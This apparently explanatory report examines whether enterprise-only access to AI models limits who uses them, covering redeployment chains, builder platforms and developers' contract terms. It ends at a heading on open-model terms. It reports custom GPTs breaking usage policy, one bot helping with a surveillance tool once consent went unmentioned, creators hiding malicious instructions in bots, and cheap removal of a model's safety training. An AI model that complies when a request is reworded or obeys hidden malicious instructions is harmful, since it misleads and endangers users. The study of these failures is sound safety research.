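# Does Enterprise-Only Access to an AI Model Limit Who Ends Up Using It?

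## What does "enterprise-only access" restrict?

Under enterprise-only access, a company that trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model offers it, or a less restricted version of it, to organisations but not to individual consumers. Some AI companies cite this as a safeguard. Organisations have names, addresses and reputations, so a company that deals only with them should find it easier to keep the model away from people who would misuse it. However, many of these organisations buy access to build products for the public. A bank can put the model in its mobile app, and a software firm can put it in a writing tool that anyone may download, so an enterprise-only model can have millions of users.

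The developer is the company that trains the model and sells access to it, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An enterprise customer is an organisation with a business agreement for access, either directly with the developer or through a cloud provider such as Amazon. The end user is the person whose request reaches the model, or a software agent acting for that person. Redeployment means that an enterprise customer uses the model in a product open to people outside the organisation.

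Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant. A traveller types a question into the company's app. The company's software adds its own instructions and sends the whole text to the model's developer, with a secret key that identifies the company's account. The developer therefore receives a request from the travel company, and the answer comes back by the same route. The traveller has no contract with the developer and may never learn which model wrote the answer.

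The channel in this example is an application programming interface (API), through which one program sends requests to another while the model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud provider runs. A developer can instead release the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, for anyone to download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out a range of options from fully closed to fully open, and its description of API access already includes use in external applications. Releasing weights is irreversible. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a developer who hosts a model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, update safeguards, revoke access and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. They cite an experiment that stripped the safety training from Llama 2-Chat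 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Enterprise-only access therefore makes sense only for hosted models, because a developer cannot keep anyone from using weights that are already public.

### Why restrict the users?

Developers increasingly defend their release decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare bodies and others adopted them later, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to them in their safety frameworks. One established definition ties the claim of safety to "a given application in a given operating environment". The people who operate a system are part of that environment,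 so when a developer restricts access to a model, its safety case assumes that only certain people will use the model, under certain conditions.

Engineers can specify the operating conditions of a single-purpose machine by describing its job. Designers of automated vehicles, for example, use an operational design domain, which specifies the conditions in which the automated system should work properly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending this idea to general AI models, and holds that a model meant for many domains needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. This is demanding for a developer that sells through an API, because its customers choose the uses and keep finding new ones after release. A small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other sectors. According to the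 *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers and regulators struggle to track all the applications that any one model supports, which makes comprehensive testing before release very difficult.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply from system safety to the previous edition of that report, draws the harsher conclusion that no model is safe in isolation and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. For many safety-critical settings, it suggests simpler models built so that engineers can analyse them.

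A developer that sells a general-purpose model cannot list all its uses, but can still narrow the setting by choosing who uses it. A hospital will probably ask medical and administrative questions, and a security firm will probably look for flaws in software. Restricting users is a fairly good substitute for restricting uses, as long as the developer can predict from a customer's identity how that customer will use the model.

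Developers have taken this reasoning furthest in cybersecurity. Defenders who want to repair a program and attackers who want to exploit it both need to find its flaws, and it is often impossible to tell from the text of a request which of the two is asking. A filter strict enough to stop every attacker would therefore also stop many defenders. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported a test in which Mythos, Anthropic's most capable class of model for security work, took 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already disclosed weakness in Windows.

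Differential access is a strategy in which the developer arranges access so that defenders gain more from the model than attackers do, and tightens access as the model's capabilities grow more dangerous. Low-risk capabilities can go to everyone. For riskier ones, the developer checks who the customer is and gives priority to defenders whose work protects many others, such as software suppliers. The most dangerous capabilities go only to a few selected defenders. Supporters of the strategy also warn against refusing everyone, because attackers may get similar capabilities from open-weight models or by theft, and defenders without access would then fall behind. A developer that follows the strategy therefore has reasons to extend access to more defenders as well as to restrict it.

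### Three arrangements under one name

A developer that describes a model as available only to businesses may mean that businesses can build public products on it, that they can use it only internally, or that the developer has admitted particular organisations to a programme. Very different groups of people can use the model under each of these arrangements.

Standard commercial terms usually give businesses access with a right of redeployment. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, begin with a notice that the services "are not for consumer use" and that other terms govern consumer products such as Claude.ai. Consumers can still use the model through a business's product, because section A.1 lets the customer build the model into products that it offers to "its own customers and end users". The terms also define "inputs" as whatever the customer or its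 users submit. The customer may not resell the services without Anthropic's approval, but building a product on them is the first use that the contract mentions.

These terms are consistent if "consumer use" is read in its contractual sense. A person may not take out this agreement for private purposes but may type prompts all day into an app whose maker has taken it out. The word "enterprise" also suggests a stricter limit than the terms impose. Anthropic offers the agreement to "you or the organization, company, or other entity that you represent", so a freelance programmer working alone appears to qualify. The agreement takes effect with an electronic click or the first use of the service.

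Other large developers have similar terms. The April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* reserved the service for professional or business purposes, "not for consumer use", and also regulated where customers could make their applications available to users. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement held customers responsible for the activities of people who reach the model through a customer's application. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require API customers to ensure that their end users follow the technical documentation. These clauses imply that the developers expect requests from people outside the customers' own staff.

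Business access for internal use only limits the model to the customer's own staff and systems. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, its contract for American schools, contains the same notice, word for word, that the services are not for consumer use. But section A.1 allows a school to make the services available to "its own employees", and only for educational purposes. Pupils are not among the users the contract defines. Although both contracts carry the same notice, one lets the model reach anyone who opens a customer's app and the other lets it reach a school's employees, so readers have to check the permission clause to learn who may use the model.

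The narrowest arrangement limits access to named, vetted participants in a programme. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable model for cybersecurity and life sciences research, only organisations that have passed its verification programmes can use the model. Anthropic also sells a generally available version of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, so the vetting limits access only to the less restricted version. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

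Such programmes can start small and grow. In June 2026, Anthropic released an earlier version, Mythos 5, only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It worked with the US government on this first deployment, which went through its existing programme, Project Glasswing. Anthropic had already announced that it would extend Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries.

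Vetting determines whom the developer admits, and an internal-use rule limits whom the admitted customer may serve. Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work, combines the two. OpenAI reviews each applicant, names the organisation, workspace and project in its approval, and forbids customers to extend the access to outsiders. It refers companies with outward-facing products to a separate partner programme. Individuals can also apply for the lower of Daybreak's two tiers if they pass an identity check and use a hardware security key, but the higher tier is open only to approved organisations. OpenAI may well know more about a vetted individual than about the end users of an ordinary business customer.

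### From the signature to the prompt

Enterprise-only access limits who can sign a contract with the developer, but it does not by itself limit who can prompt the model. For example, a developer might have 100 enterprise customers, of which 99 use the model internally with 1,000 employees each and one runs a free app with five million users. The model would then have about 5.1 million end users, 98% of them through the app. Rejecting half of the other customers would barely change that total. To know how many people can prompt the model and who they are, the developer needs to know what each customer does with its access, not just how many customers it has.

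The case for restricting access rests partly on accountability, not only on keeping the number of users small. An enterprise customer is an identifiable party that has accepted obligations and stands to lose something by breaking them. The developer has fewer anonymous accounts to police, and it can withdraw access when something goes wrong. Toh and Jain build on these advantages in their proposal, which would let people use modest models anonymously but reserve the most capable ones for vetted organisations and purposes, with records that trace each use to an accountable party. They do not claim that this would eliminate misuse, and OpenAI does not claim that its own checks would either. Its application form for organisations, *Request Daybreak Access*, describes the identity and use-case questions as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and presents them as an addition to the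 company's other safeguards.

These advantages may not extend beyond the developer's direct customer, because redeployment lets that customer's own users reach the model. The travel company is accountable, but neither it nor the developer may know who the traveller is. Someone the developer would refuse as a direct customer can open an account with a product built on the model, perhaps with only an email address. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and notes that harms can be difficult to trace to particular design choices.

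Revocation has the same weakness. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic may suspend some or all of a customer's access if the customer or any of its users breaks the rules. That threat is proportionate for a firm that uses the model internally, because the firm can discipline or dismiss the offender. But if the customer makes a popular app, a full suspension would cut off every user because of one person's conduct, and that person could move to another app built on the same model.

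## How does a model sold to businesses reach the public again?

In the travel company's app, only one business stands between the traveller and the developer, but often there are several. Developers authorise businesses to buy the model from a cloud provider, or to build on another company's service that did so. The more businesses a request passes through, the less the developer is likely to know about the person who typed it.

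### Five authorised routes

The most direct route is a consumer app that calls the developer's API. In 2023, for example, the language-learning company Duolingo launched a subscription in which learners practise conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4. In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic says it offers customers the means to "build, deploy, and scale their own applications" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Rijo's examples of what customers might build include a retailer's customer service bot, which would serve shoppers, and an agency's reporting system, which might serve only its own staff.

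A software vendor can also add the model to a product that people already have. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) cites Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's phones and computers, as an example of a product with OpenAI's models inside. When Apple first added ChatGPT, people could use it without an OpenAI account. A vendor can gain users much faster than the maker of a new app can, because a software update delivers the model to people who may never have looked for it. The paper warns that faults in the underlying model may then spread to every application that uses it.

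Cloud marketplaces open the model to more businesses, which may never deal with the developer's sales staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division sells Anthropic's Claude models to its own enterprise customers through a platform called Bedrock. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that Amazon hosts and manages Bedrock, Google does the same for its Vertex AI platform, and customers pay the cloud provider. The terms also state that the platforms' technology does not give Anthropic access to a customer's instance, including its prompts and answers. Marketplace customers can build consumer products, just as the developer's direct customers can.

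A routing service offers models from many developers under one account, so customers can switch between them without signing a new contract. DataRobot, which sells a platform for building AI applications, works partly in this way. DataRobot's *AI Policy* (2026) lists models from Anthropic, Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Mistral and others, and the users it covers include people on free trials. Many Claude models are listed twice, once direct from Anthropic and once through Amazon's Bedrock. Prompts to the direct version go to Anthropic, while prompts to the Bedrock version go to Amazon's servers and may never reach Anthropic. DataRobot's customer chooses the version, and the person typing probably cannot tell which one they are using.

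DataRobot's two lists of Claude models include Claude Fable 5 but no version of Mythos, as one would expect if Anthropic offers Mythos only through its vetted programmes.

The longest route is through a chatbot builder, whose customers use it to build services for their own users. Pickaxe, which sells such a builder, invites creators to turn a chatbot into "a branded tool you can distribute to your own audience", and gives a paid coaching product as an example. If the builder holds the agreement with the model's developer, a coach selling that product does not need one. The coach may be an individual paying by credit card, and the clients can be anyone.

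### One request, four companies

Suppose a tutor sells essay help through a chatbot on their website. The tutor built the chatbot on a platform that gets Claude from Amazon Bedrock. A student logs in with an email address and asks how to improve an opening paragraph.

The website passes the question to the builder. The builder's software adds the tutor's saved instructions before the question, such as to comment on the essay but not write it, and may add some general rules of its own. The builder then sends the combined text to Bedrock under its own account, so Amazon receives it as a request from the builder, along with requests from all the builder's other bots. Anthropic's model writes the answer on servers Amazon manages, and the answer returns to the student by the same path.

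The table shows what each company typically knows and controls, though the details vary with the contracts and how the builder has set up its service.

| Company | What it knows about the student | Does it see the prompt? | Which instructions does it write? | Whom can it cut off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Email address, perhaps payment details | Only if the builder shares conversation records | The bot's role and limits | The student |
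| Builder platform | The student's login, if it runs the login system; otherwise only that the request came from the tutor's bot | Yes | Perhaps general rules for all bots | The tutor, and the student if it runs the login |
| Amazon, the cloud host | Only that the request came from the builder's account | Its servers process it | None | The builder |
| Anthropic, the developer | Usually nothing | Not by default | None, though its training shapes how the model follows the others' instructions | The builder, probably through Amazon |

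If Anthropic designates a model as a "Covered Model", customers agree that Anthropic may keep and review their prompts and the model's answers, even when these pass through a cloud platform. Anthropic could then read what the student asked, but it still would not learn who the student is unless the prompt revealed it or the companies in between passed on an identifier.

Companies further from the student also have less precise ways to cut off access. If the student starts using the bot to write scam emails, the tutor can close just that student's account, although the student can return with a new email address. The builder can close the tutor's bot, but this would also cut off the tutor's other students. Amazon can suspend the builder, but this would shut down every bot the builder runs on Bedrock, including those of unrelated coaches and shops. Amazon and Anthropic would therefore need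 to ask the builder to find the student's account, and the builder might need to ask the tutor.

Even within one organisation, withdrawing a model can take several steps. Databricks, a data company, hosts models from several developers, and by default all of a customer's users can call all of them. Databricks' *Foundation model Unity Catalog permissions* describes a control, still in preview, that lets an administrator remove this permission. Ordinary pay-as-you-go calls then stop immediately. But if the customer has reserved capacity for a model, applications can keep using it until someone manually deletes the connection to that model. An administrator who did not know this could believe the model was off while an application was still using it.

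The table also assumes that every company in the chain is honest. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) considers that a deployer, meaning a company that serves the model to others, might lie about which model it runs, or that an end user might spread requests over many false accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for monitoring models in use, verifying claims about them or enforcing rules on them, and found that fifteen already rest on technology in commercial production. However, Ansari concluded that these fifteen are ready only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. In the tutor's chain, the deployers are the tutor and the builder, and Anthropic chose neither individually.

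Ansari also explains why customers are harder to check at this stage. Proposals to make cloud companies verify their customers mostly concern the training of large models, where a few customers commit to long, expensive jobs. A finished model receives a very large number of small requests, often generated by software.

### How many people does this reach?

Developers publish some figures on the organisations that buy from them. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 11,900 Anthropic customers spend more than $100,000, and that the company's revenue rose to $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, from $1.163 billion a year earlier. The revenue came from subscriptions and from metered usage, in which customers pay for the amount of text the model processes. Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data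 from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

None of these figures measures the number of end users, and spending is a poor guide to it. A consultant told Axios that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, though the story is second-hand. According to Rijo, Claude costs less than $75 a month on average for an office worker who has it through an employer's enterprise plan and does not write code. At $75 each, the same amount would cover about 6.7 million such workers for a month.

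No public figures appear to exist for how many people use Anthropic's or OpenAI's models through other companies' products, or for how business use divides between internal tools and products for the public. Metered revenue doesn't show this split, because a developer can bill customers the same way for an internal coding agent and a public chatbot. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a particular enterprise-only model has thousands of end users or many millions.

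### What people publish on builder platforms

Researchers have looked more closely at one builder platform, OpenAI's GPT Store, where ChatGPT users publish "custom GPTs". These chatbots run on OpenAI's models with their creators' own instructions. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, a 2025 paper, puts the number created since the store's launch at more than three million. Creators need no programming skill. They write the instructions in ordinary language and can add documents for the bot to consult and connections to outside services. Users and outside reviewers cannot see the instructions.

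The GPT Store resembles the tutor's chain, because a creator whom OpenAI does not employ writes hidden instructions for strangers to use. The store was not enterprise-only, since individuals with personal accounts could publish there. OpenAI had far more control over it than Anthropic has in the tutor's chain, since OpenAI ran both the models and the store, and its rules required a review of each bot before publication. If rule-breaking bots were common even there, a developer with less control should not expect fewer of them on its customers' platforms.

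Bots that broke OpenAI's rules were easy to find from early on. OpenAI prohibited bots dedicated to romantic companionship, yet *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found several by searching for "girlfriend". To measure the problem systematically, Rodriguez and colleagues later searched the store with keywords for romance, cybersecurity and academic work. They collected 821 bots and tested the 782 that had a description and worked throughout. For each bot, GPT-4o wrote five direct requests meant to make it break the relevant rule. An academic bot might be asked to write a student's assignment, and a cybersecurity bot might be asked for a tool to monitor someone without consent. GPT-4o then judged the answers against a detailed version of OpenAI's policy, and a bot counted as non-compliant if any of its five answers broke the policy.

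By this standard, 459 of the 782 bots (58.7%) broke the rules. The rate was 98.0% for romantic bots, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. The automated judge seems reliable, as its verdicts matched a human annotator's on 39 of 40 test answers. But the overall rate depends heavily on which bots the researchers looked for. The 98.0% is unsurprising, because a bot that turns up in a search for "girlfriend" probably breaks a ban on romantic companions by doing what its creator intended. The study does not estimate the rate for the whole store.

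Rodriguez and colleagues regard the rate they found among the bots they tested as a lower bound, because they used only direct requests. They also wrote deceptive requests, such as one presented as part of a fictional story, but left them out of the main study because human annotators could barely agree on which answers broke the rules. A single bot could also respond differently to nearly identical requests. One cybersecurity bot helped with a monitoring tool for network administration, refused when the request mentioned that the target had not consented, and helped again when the researchers left out any mention of consent.

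The researchers then tested whether the violations came from the creators or the underlying models. They put 688 of the sets of requests to ordinary ChatGPT running GPT-4, and it got the same verdict as the custom bot in 93% of cases. In 34 cases only the custom bot broke the rules, and in 14 only GPT-4 did. Customisation made things somewhat worse, and some romantic bots included links to outside services that advertised similar chatbots, which the base models did not produce. But most of the violations came from the base model, so vetting creators more strictly would have prevented relatively few of them. A fix to the model would have reached every bot at once.

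Other harms come from the creators. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers used a monitoring system called GPTracker to collect more than 750,000 custom GPTs over eight months. They found that some creators hid malicious instructions in their bots, connected them to outside services or sent users to phishing and malware sites. A safer base model would not necessarily stop this, because the creator can do the damage through a link or an outside service. Checks on who publishes custom GPTs could help here.

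OpenAI's response to the compliance study suggests that enforcement was slow. Rodriguez and colleagues emailed the company their evidence, and five days later it asked them to report each bot separately through a public form. They considered this impractical for so many bots. Two weeks after that exchange, seven of the bots they had reported were no longer in the store.

Cost is unlikely to keep OpenAI from testing every bot. The researchers spent $10.06 on generating the requests and judging the answers for all 782 bots. At the same price per bot, three million would cost a little under $40,000, although OpenAI would also have to pay for running the bots themselves. OpenAI also would not be bound by the prompt limits it sets for outsiders. *Do No Harm?* (2026), a study of medical bots in the same store, found 6,233 of them but sampled only 1,500, including the 1,000 with the most conversations,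 because testing them all at about 100 prompts every three hours would have taken more than a year.

The compliance study's violation rates describe older models and a format, custom GPTs, that OpenAI is retiring. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, one of the base models the study used for comparison, from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Creating and editing GPTs*, and people with personal accounts can no longer create or publish custom GPTs. OpenAI is moving creators to plugins, which also combine instructions, files and connected apps. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs, with an extension to February 2027 for some organisations.

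Some of the replacements are for internal use. In April 2026, OpenAI launched workspace agents, which Hodge describes in *OpenAI Launches Shared AI Agents Designed to Automate Team Workflows* as a successor to custom GPTs for teams inside a company. These would not suit creators who serve the public. Pickaxe's guide to the retirement suggests that such creators consider moving their bots to their own branded tools. Creators who do so leave a store that the model's developer runs and reviews for a platform where the developer may be only a supplier.

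## What must customers pass on to their own users?

A contract normally binds only the parties that agreed to it. In the tutor example, the chatbot builder has accepted Anthropic's terms, but the student has not. If the student uses the bot to write scam emails, Anthropic can probably claim that the builder broke their contract, but may have no contract claim against the student. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) contrasts contracts with patents and copyrights, which an owner can enforce against anyone.

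The usual answer to this problem is flow-down, a contractual duty to impose the same restrictions on the next party in the chain. Anthropic would require the builder to forbid scams in its contract with the tutor, and to make the tutor do the same in its terms with the student. Anthropic still could not sue the student, but it could complain to the builder, the builder could enforce its contract against the tutor, and the tutor could close the student's account. This works only if every company in the chain includes the restriction in its contract and enforces it.

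A developer can also hold the customer responsible for whatever its users do and leave the customer to control them. Or it can require a third-party right, a clause in the customer's contract with the user that the developer can enforce itself.

### Anthropic's terms, clause by clause

In its Commercial Terms, Anthropic relies mainly on holding the customer responsible. Section D.2 lets "Customer and its Users" use the services only if they comply with the terms, which include the company's Usage Policy and its list of supported countries. The terms' definition of users seems to cover both the tutor and the student.

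The student never agreed to section D.2, so it probably puts no duty on the student. The builder carries the risk, because section D.5 makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. However, section D.2 does not require the builder to add anything to its contract with the tutor, so it is not strictly a flow-down clause. Section D.3 does require customers to give their users one warning, that the model's factual claims may be false and need checking.

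Section D.4 bans unapproved resale and forbids customers to help anyone else resell. It does not define resale, so it is unclear how resale differs from building a product, which the terms allow. Some cases are plainly one or the other: the travel company's booking assistant is a product, and a service that forwards prompts to Claude unchanged and charges by the word is resale. A chatbot builder falls somewhere between them, since its customers pay largely for access to a model they can instruct as they like.

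Under section I.3, Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that one of the customer's users is breaking the rules. It does not have to give the 30 days' notice normally required to end the contract. It must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem, but it owes nothing for business lost in the meantime. Because a customer can be suspended without being at fault, even a careful one has a strong reason to monitor its users, though the section does not specify how much monitoring is enough.

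Under Section K.2, if an outsider sues Anthropic because of what a customer's users typed, or because they used the model in breach of the rules, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. This promise to cover another party's losses is called an indemnity. Section L.3 caps what either side can owe the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months and rules out claims for lost profits or goodwill, but neither limit applies to the indemnity.

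Suppose the builder paid Anthropic $50,000 last year, and a victim of the student's scam sues Anthropic and wins $2 million. The builder owes the full $2 million plus the cost of the defence, unless the claim arose from Anthropic's own misconduct or breach. If nobody sues but the episode costs Anthropic $2 million in investigations and lost customers, the builder owes at most $50,000, and nothing for the lost customers.

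A customer therefore faces a large bill only if a victim traces the harm to Anthropic and takes legal action. Even then, a small builder might go bankrupt before paying. The builder could try to recover the money from the tutor, but only if its own terms contain a similar indemnity. This gives customers a selfish reason to pass restrictions on even when the developer doesn't ask them to.

Anthropic's July 2025 terms for US government buyers waive the indemnity for federal bodies subject to the Anti-Deficiency Act, a law against committing money that Congress has not approved. Changes to the Usage Policy normally do not bind these buyers until their current order ends. Anthropic can still cut off access immediately if any user breaks the terms, so with these customers it relies much more on that threat than on financial liability.

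### From "reasonable efforts" to rules for every end user

Anthropic's March 2024 terms for customers using Claude on Google's Vertex AI platform were less strict, requiring only "reasonable efforts" to ensure that users complied (Anthropic, 2024). A builder that wrote sensible rules, checked its tutors and closed bad accounts would probably have met this duty even if one student violated the terms. Under the current wording, the student's conduct counts against the builder regardless of its efforts.

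The new wording moves risk to the customer, but it is not stricter in every way. The 2024 clause required customers to take some action regarding their users. Section D.2 now specifies only the result, so a customer that expects never to get caught could do nothing. The 2024 terms were looser in other ways, since they did not ban resale and Anthropic had to go through Google to suspend a customer.

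Anthropic's *Usage Policy* goes further than either contract by covering end users directly. In November 2026, it applied to "anyone who submits inputs" to Anthropic's products or services, including end users of other companies' products that integrate Claude. Under that wording, the student has to follow it.

The policy may not, however, bind the student as a contract. According to Henderson and Lemley, most American courts hold people to a website's terms only if the site gave them reasonable notice, for example through a conspicuous link, which the tutor's site may lack. Anthropic requires public chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but allows them to leave out the names Anthropic and Claude. A student could therefore break Anthropic's policy without being told that Anthropic was involved, and a court would probably not treat that as a breach of contract.

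The policy still matters in practice because Section D.2 makes customers responsible for compliance with it, and Anthropic's monitoring team uses it to decide whom to warn, slow down or cut off. The policy also closes one gap in the resale clause by barring services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is making the request.

Customers have to carry out some of the policy's rules themselves. If the tutor's bot gave personal medical or legal advice, a qualified person would have to review each recommendation before the student received it, and Anthropic could hardly tell from the prompts whether anyone had. The policy also forbids getting around Anthropic's bans by giving banned people access, but a customer would have trouble knowing who those people are.

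### A right to enforce someone else's contract

Google has used third-party rights for some of its most capable services. The July 2026 version of its *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* applies to Google Cloud features that the company designates as "Advanced AI". Section 2 covers partners, the companies that Google has appointed to resell or supply its cloud products. When a partner supplies Advanced AI to a "Non-TOS Customer", their contract must impose obligations equivalent to those in the addendum and give Google rights that Google can enforce itself.

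Section 2 solves the problem of the missing contract for one step in the chain. Otherwise, only the partner could enforce its agreement with the buyer, but section 2 lets Google act even if the partner has gone out of business or does not want to upset a good client.

The addendum does not define "Non-TOS Customer" and leaves its meaning to the main agreement between Google and the partner. The name suggests a buyer that has a contract with the partner but has not accepted Google's own terms of service. On that reading, section 2 covers a retailer that buys Google's model from a reseller, but not the shoppers who use the retailer's chatbot. If the retailer bought directly from Google, it would accept the addendum itself and section 2 would not apply. Section 2 gives Google no right against a shopper in either case.

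The rights are also narrow. They match Google's rights under the addendum, which mostly concern storing prompts and answers for a limited time and reviewing them for violations. Google can enforce its right to that review against the reseller's customer, but Section 2 does not expressly let Google sue that customer for running a scam.

### OpenAI, xAI and a vendor in the middle

Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes customers responsible for everyone who reaches the model through their applications. The version of its services agreement that the US government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026 also requires customers to promise that they "will not permit" end users to do certain things (OpenAI, 2026). A builder that knew nothing of the student's scam could argue that it had not permitted it, but would still be responsible for the student's activity under the general rule.

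OpenAI uses true flow-down for at least one feature, Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. Under its November 2026 terms, customers must require their end users to follow OpenAI's rules. Users may not copy a person's voice without consent, must disclose that AI generated the speech, and may not deliberately remove the markers OpenAI uses to identify the speech's origin. Flow-down makes particular sense here because a fake voice can cause harm after the recording has left the customer's app.

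OpenAI's *Business Terms* appear to be older, since they still refer to ChatGPT Team and DALL·E. They differ from Anthropic's approach in two more ways. OpenAI could suspend either the customer's access or a single end user's, which would let other users keep access if OpenAI could tell them apart. The customer also had to indemnify OpenAI against any third-party claim related to the customer's application, even if nobody had broken a rule.

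The most demanding of these contracts comes from xAI, the developer of the Grok models. xAI's April 2025 *Enterprise Customer Agreement* states that xAI has no direct contract with end users, so it requires customers to have their own agreements with them. Those agreements must include an acceptable use policy and protect xAI at least as well as xAI's own terms do. If xAI or the customer suspects that an end user has broken the rules, it must promptly tell the other, and the two must cooperate to investigate.

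xAI also plans for a platform of platforms, a service whose own customers build further services for further users. The chatbot builder in the tutor's chain is one. A customer may let its users build products of their own only if its order form permits this, and the duties concerning end users then extend to the users of those further products. And whereas Anthropic caps its own claims for breach at a year's fees, xAI lifts its cap for breaches of the section that contains the flow-down duty. It still cannot claim indirect losses such as lost profits.

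Vendors in the middle of a chain have to write such duties into their own customers' terms. IPsoft, which sells business automation software, did so in its *Generative AI Terms* (2024). Under Section 7, customers agree to follow the policies of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and the section links to each. IPsoft explains that these rules may duplicate its own, but it is "obligated to notify you that they may apply". Section 8 adds IPsoft's own restrictions, such as a ban on harmful or discriminatory uses, and customers promise not to let anyone else break them.

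On paper the restrictions have survived this handover. In practice, a customer would have to read four companies' policies and work out which of them covers the feature it is using. The links also age. IPsoft's entry for Google names PaLM, a model family that Google has since replaced with Gemini, and points to particular sections of Google's service terms, although such numbers can change. (In its addendum, Google refers to sections of the same terms with the word "currently".)

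IPsoft's AI terms also do not require its customers to put the restrictions into contracts with their own users. Under these terms, a bank that used IPsoft's software to answer the public would have to follow Anthropic's policy but would not have to show it to anyone who used its chatbot.

### Would a court enforce the restrictions?

Many of these restrictions may be hard to enforce even against people who agreed to them. Software companies usually enforce their licences through copyright. A user who breaks the licence loses permission to copy the program and becomes an infringer. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI developers probably cannot do this, because American copyright law protects the work of human authors and an automated process produces both a model's weights and its answers. Many developers also disclaim ownership of the answers. Developers are therefore left mainly with contract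 law.

Contract claims can fail because federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that are in substance copyright claims. American appeals courts disagree about when a contract claim falls into that category. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one court held that a claim based on a simple contract between two parties is not preempted. In 2022, another refused to let Genius, a website of song lyrics it did not own, use its terms of service to stop Google from displaying its transcriptions. In 2024, William Alsup, a judge in California, dismissed claims by the social network X against a company that had scraped its users' public posts, objecting that X was using its terms to create a private copyright system.

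Henderson and Lemley conclude that developers' bans on competition are the most vulnerable to legal challenge. For example, a rule against training a rival model on Claude's answers restricts the copying of text that Anthropic does not claim to own. Rules against misuse are more likely to survive a challenge, because a ban on impersonation protects people's privacy and a ban on malicious code protects public safety. The misuse rules matter most for a safety argument, but Henderson and Lemley think they could also fail if other courts adopt Alsup's reasoning.

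Alsup's reasoning may also favour enterprise-only access, because he objected to standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users and did not extend that objection to negotiated contracts between two sophisticated parties. A developer's agreement with a large bank resembles a negotiated contract, so its restrictions should be easier to defend, but the terms that the bank's customers click through resemble X's standard terms. Legal support for the restrictions is therefore probably strongest between the developer and its direct customer, and weakest at the end of the chain, where flow-down is supposed to help. This is American law, though, and Anthropic's European customers contract under Irish law.

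When Henderson and Lemley published their article in December 2024, they knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its use restrictions, despite clear cases of misuse. They doubt that cost explains this, since the developers are among the largest companies in the world. One explanation they offer is that winning such a case could strengthen claims against the developers themselves, many of which trained their models on material scraped from other companies' websites, perhaps in breach of those sites' terms. Outsiders also might not hear of every dispute, since Anthropic's terms, for example, send disputes with customers to arbitration, which is usually private.

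Instead, developers close accounts. In January 2024, a political group supporting Dean Phillips's campaign for US president used an OpenAI model in a bot that imitated the candidate. OpenAI banned the account of the developer who had built it. OpenAI didn't need to go to court or have a contract with the voters who talked to the bot, but it had to notice the bot first. Henderson and Lemley write that such enforcement requires detailed monitoring, and that it is unclear how much of it takes place.

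Little information exists about how often developers enforce their policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman's 2024 review of 30 developers' policies, reports that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification for enforcement actions. Klyman also notes that large customers can negotiate their own contracts, which may differ from the published policy in ways the public cannot see. Anthropic openly reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for some government customers.

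Klyman thinks unenforced policies can still help, because most companies and users are not trying to cause harm and many will follow a clear rule that nobody checks. This seems right for the tutor, who has a business to protect and may not know that a certain use is forbidden. It is much less reassuring about the student with the scam emails, who already knows they are forbidden.

Contract terms matter most when the model itself does not refuse a prohibited request. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice. The developers' terms told customers not to allow these uses, but the developers had not trained the models to refuse them. If any company between the developer and the end user had failed to pass the restriction on, nothing would have stopped that user from getting the advice.

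### What happened to the terms of open models

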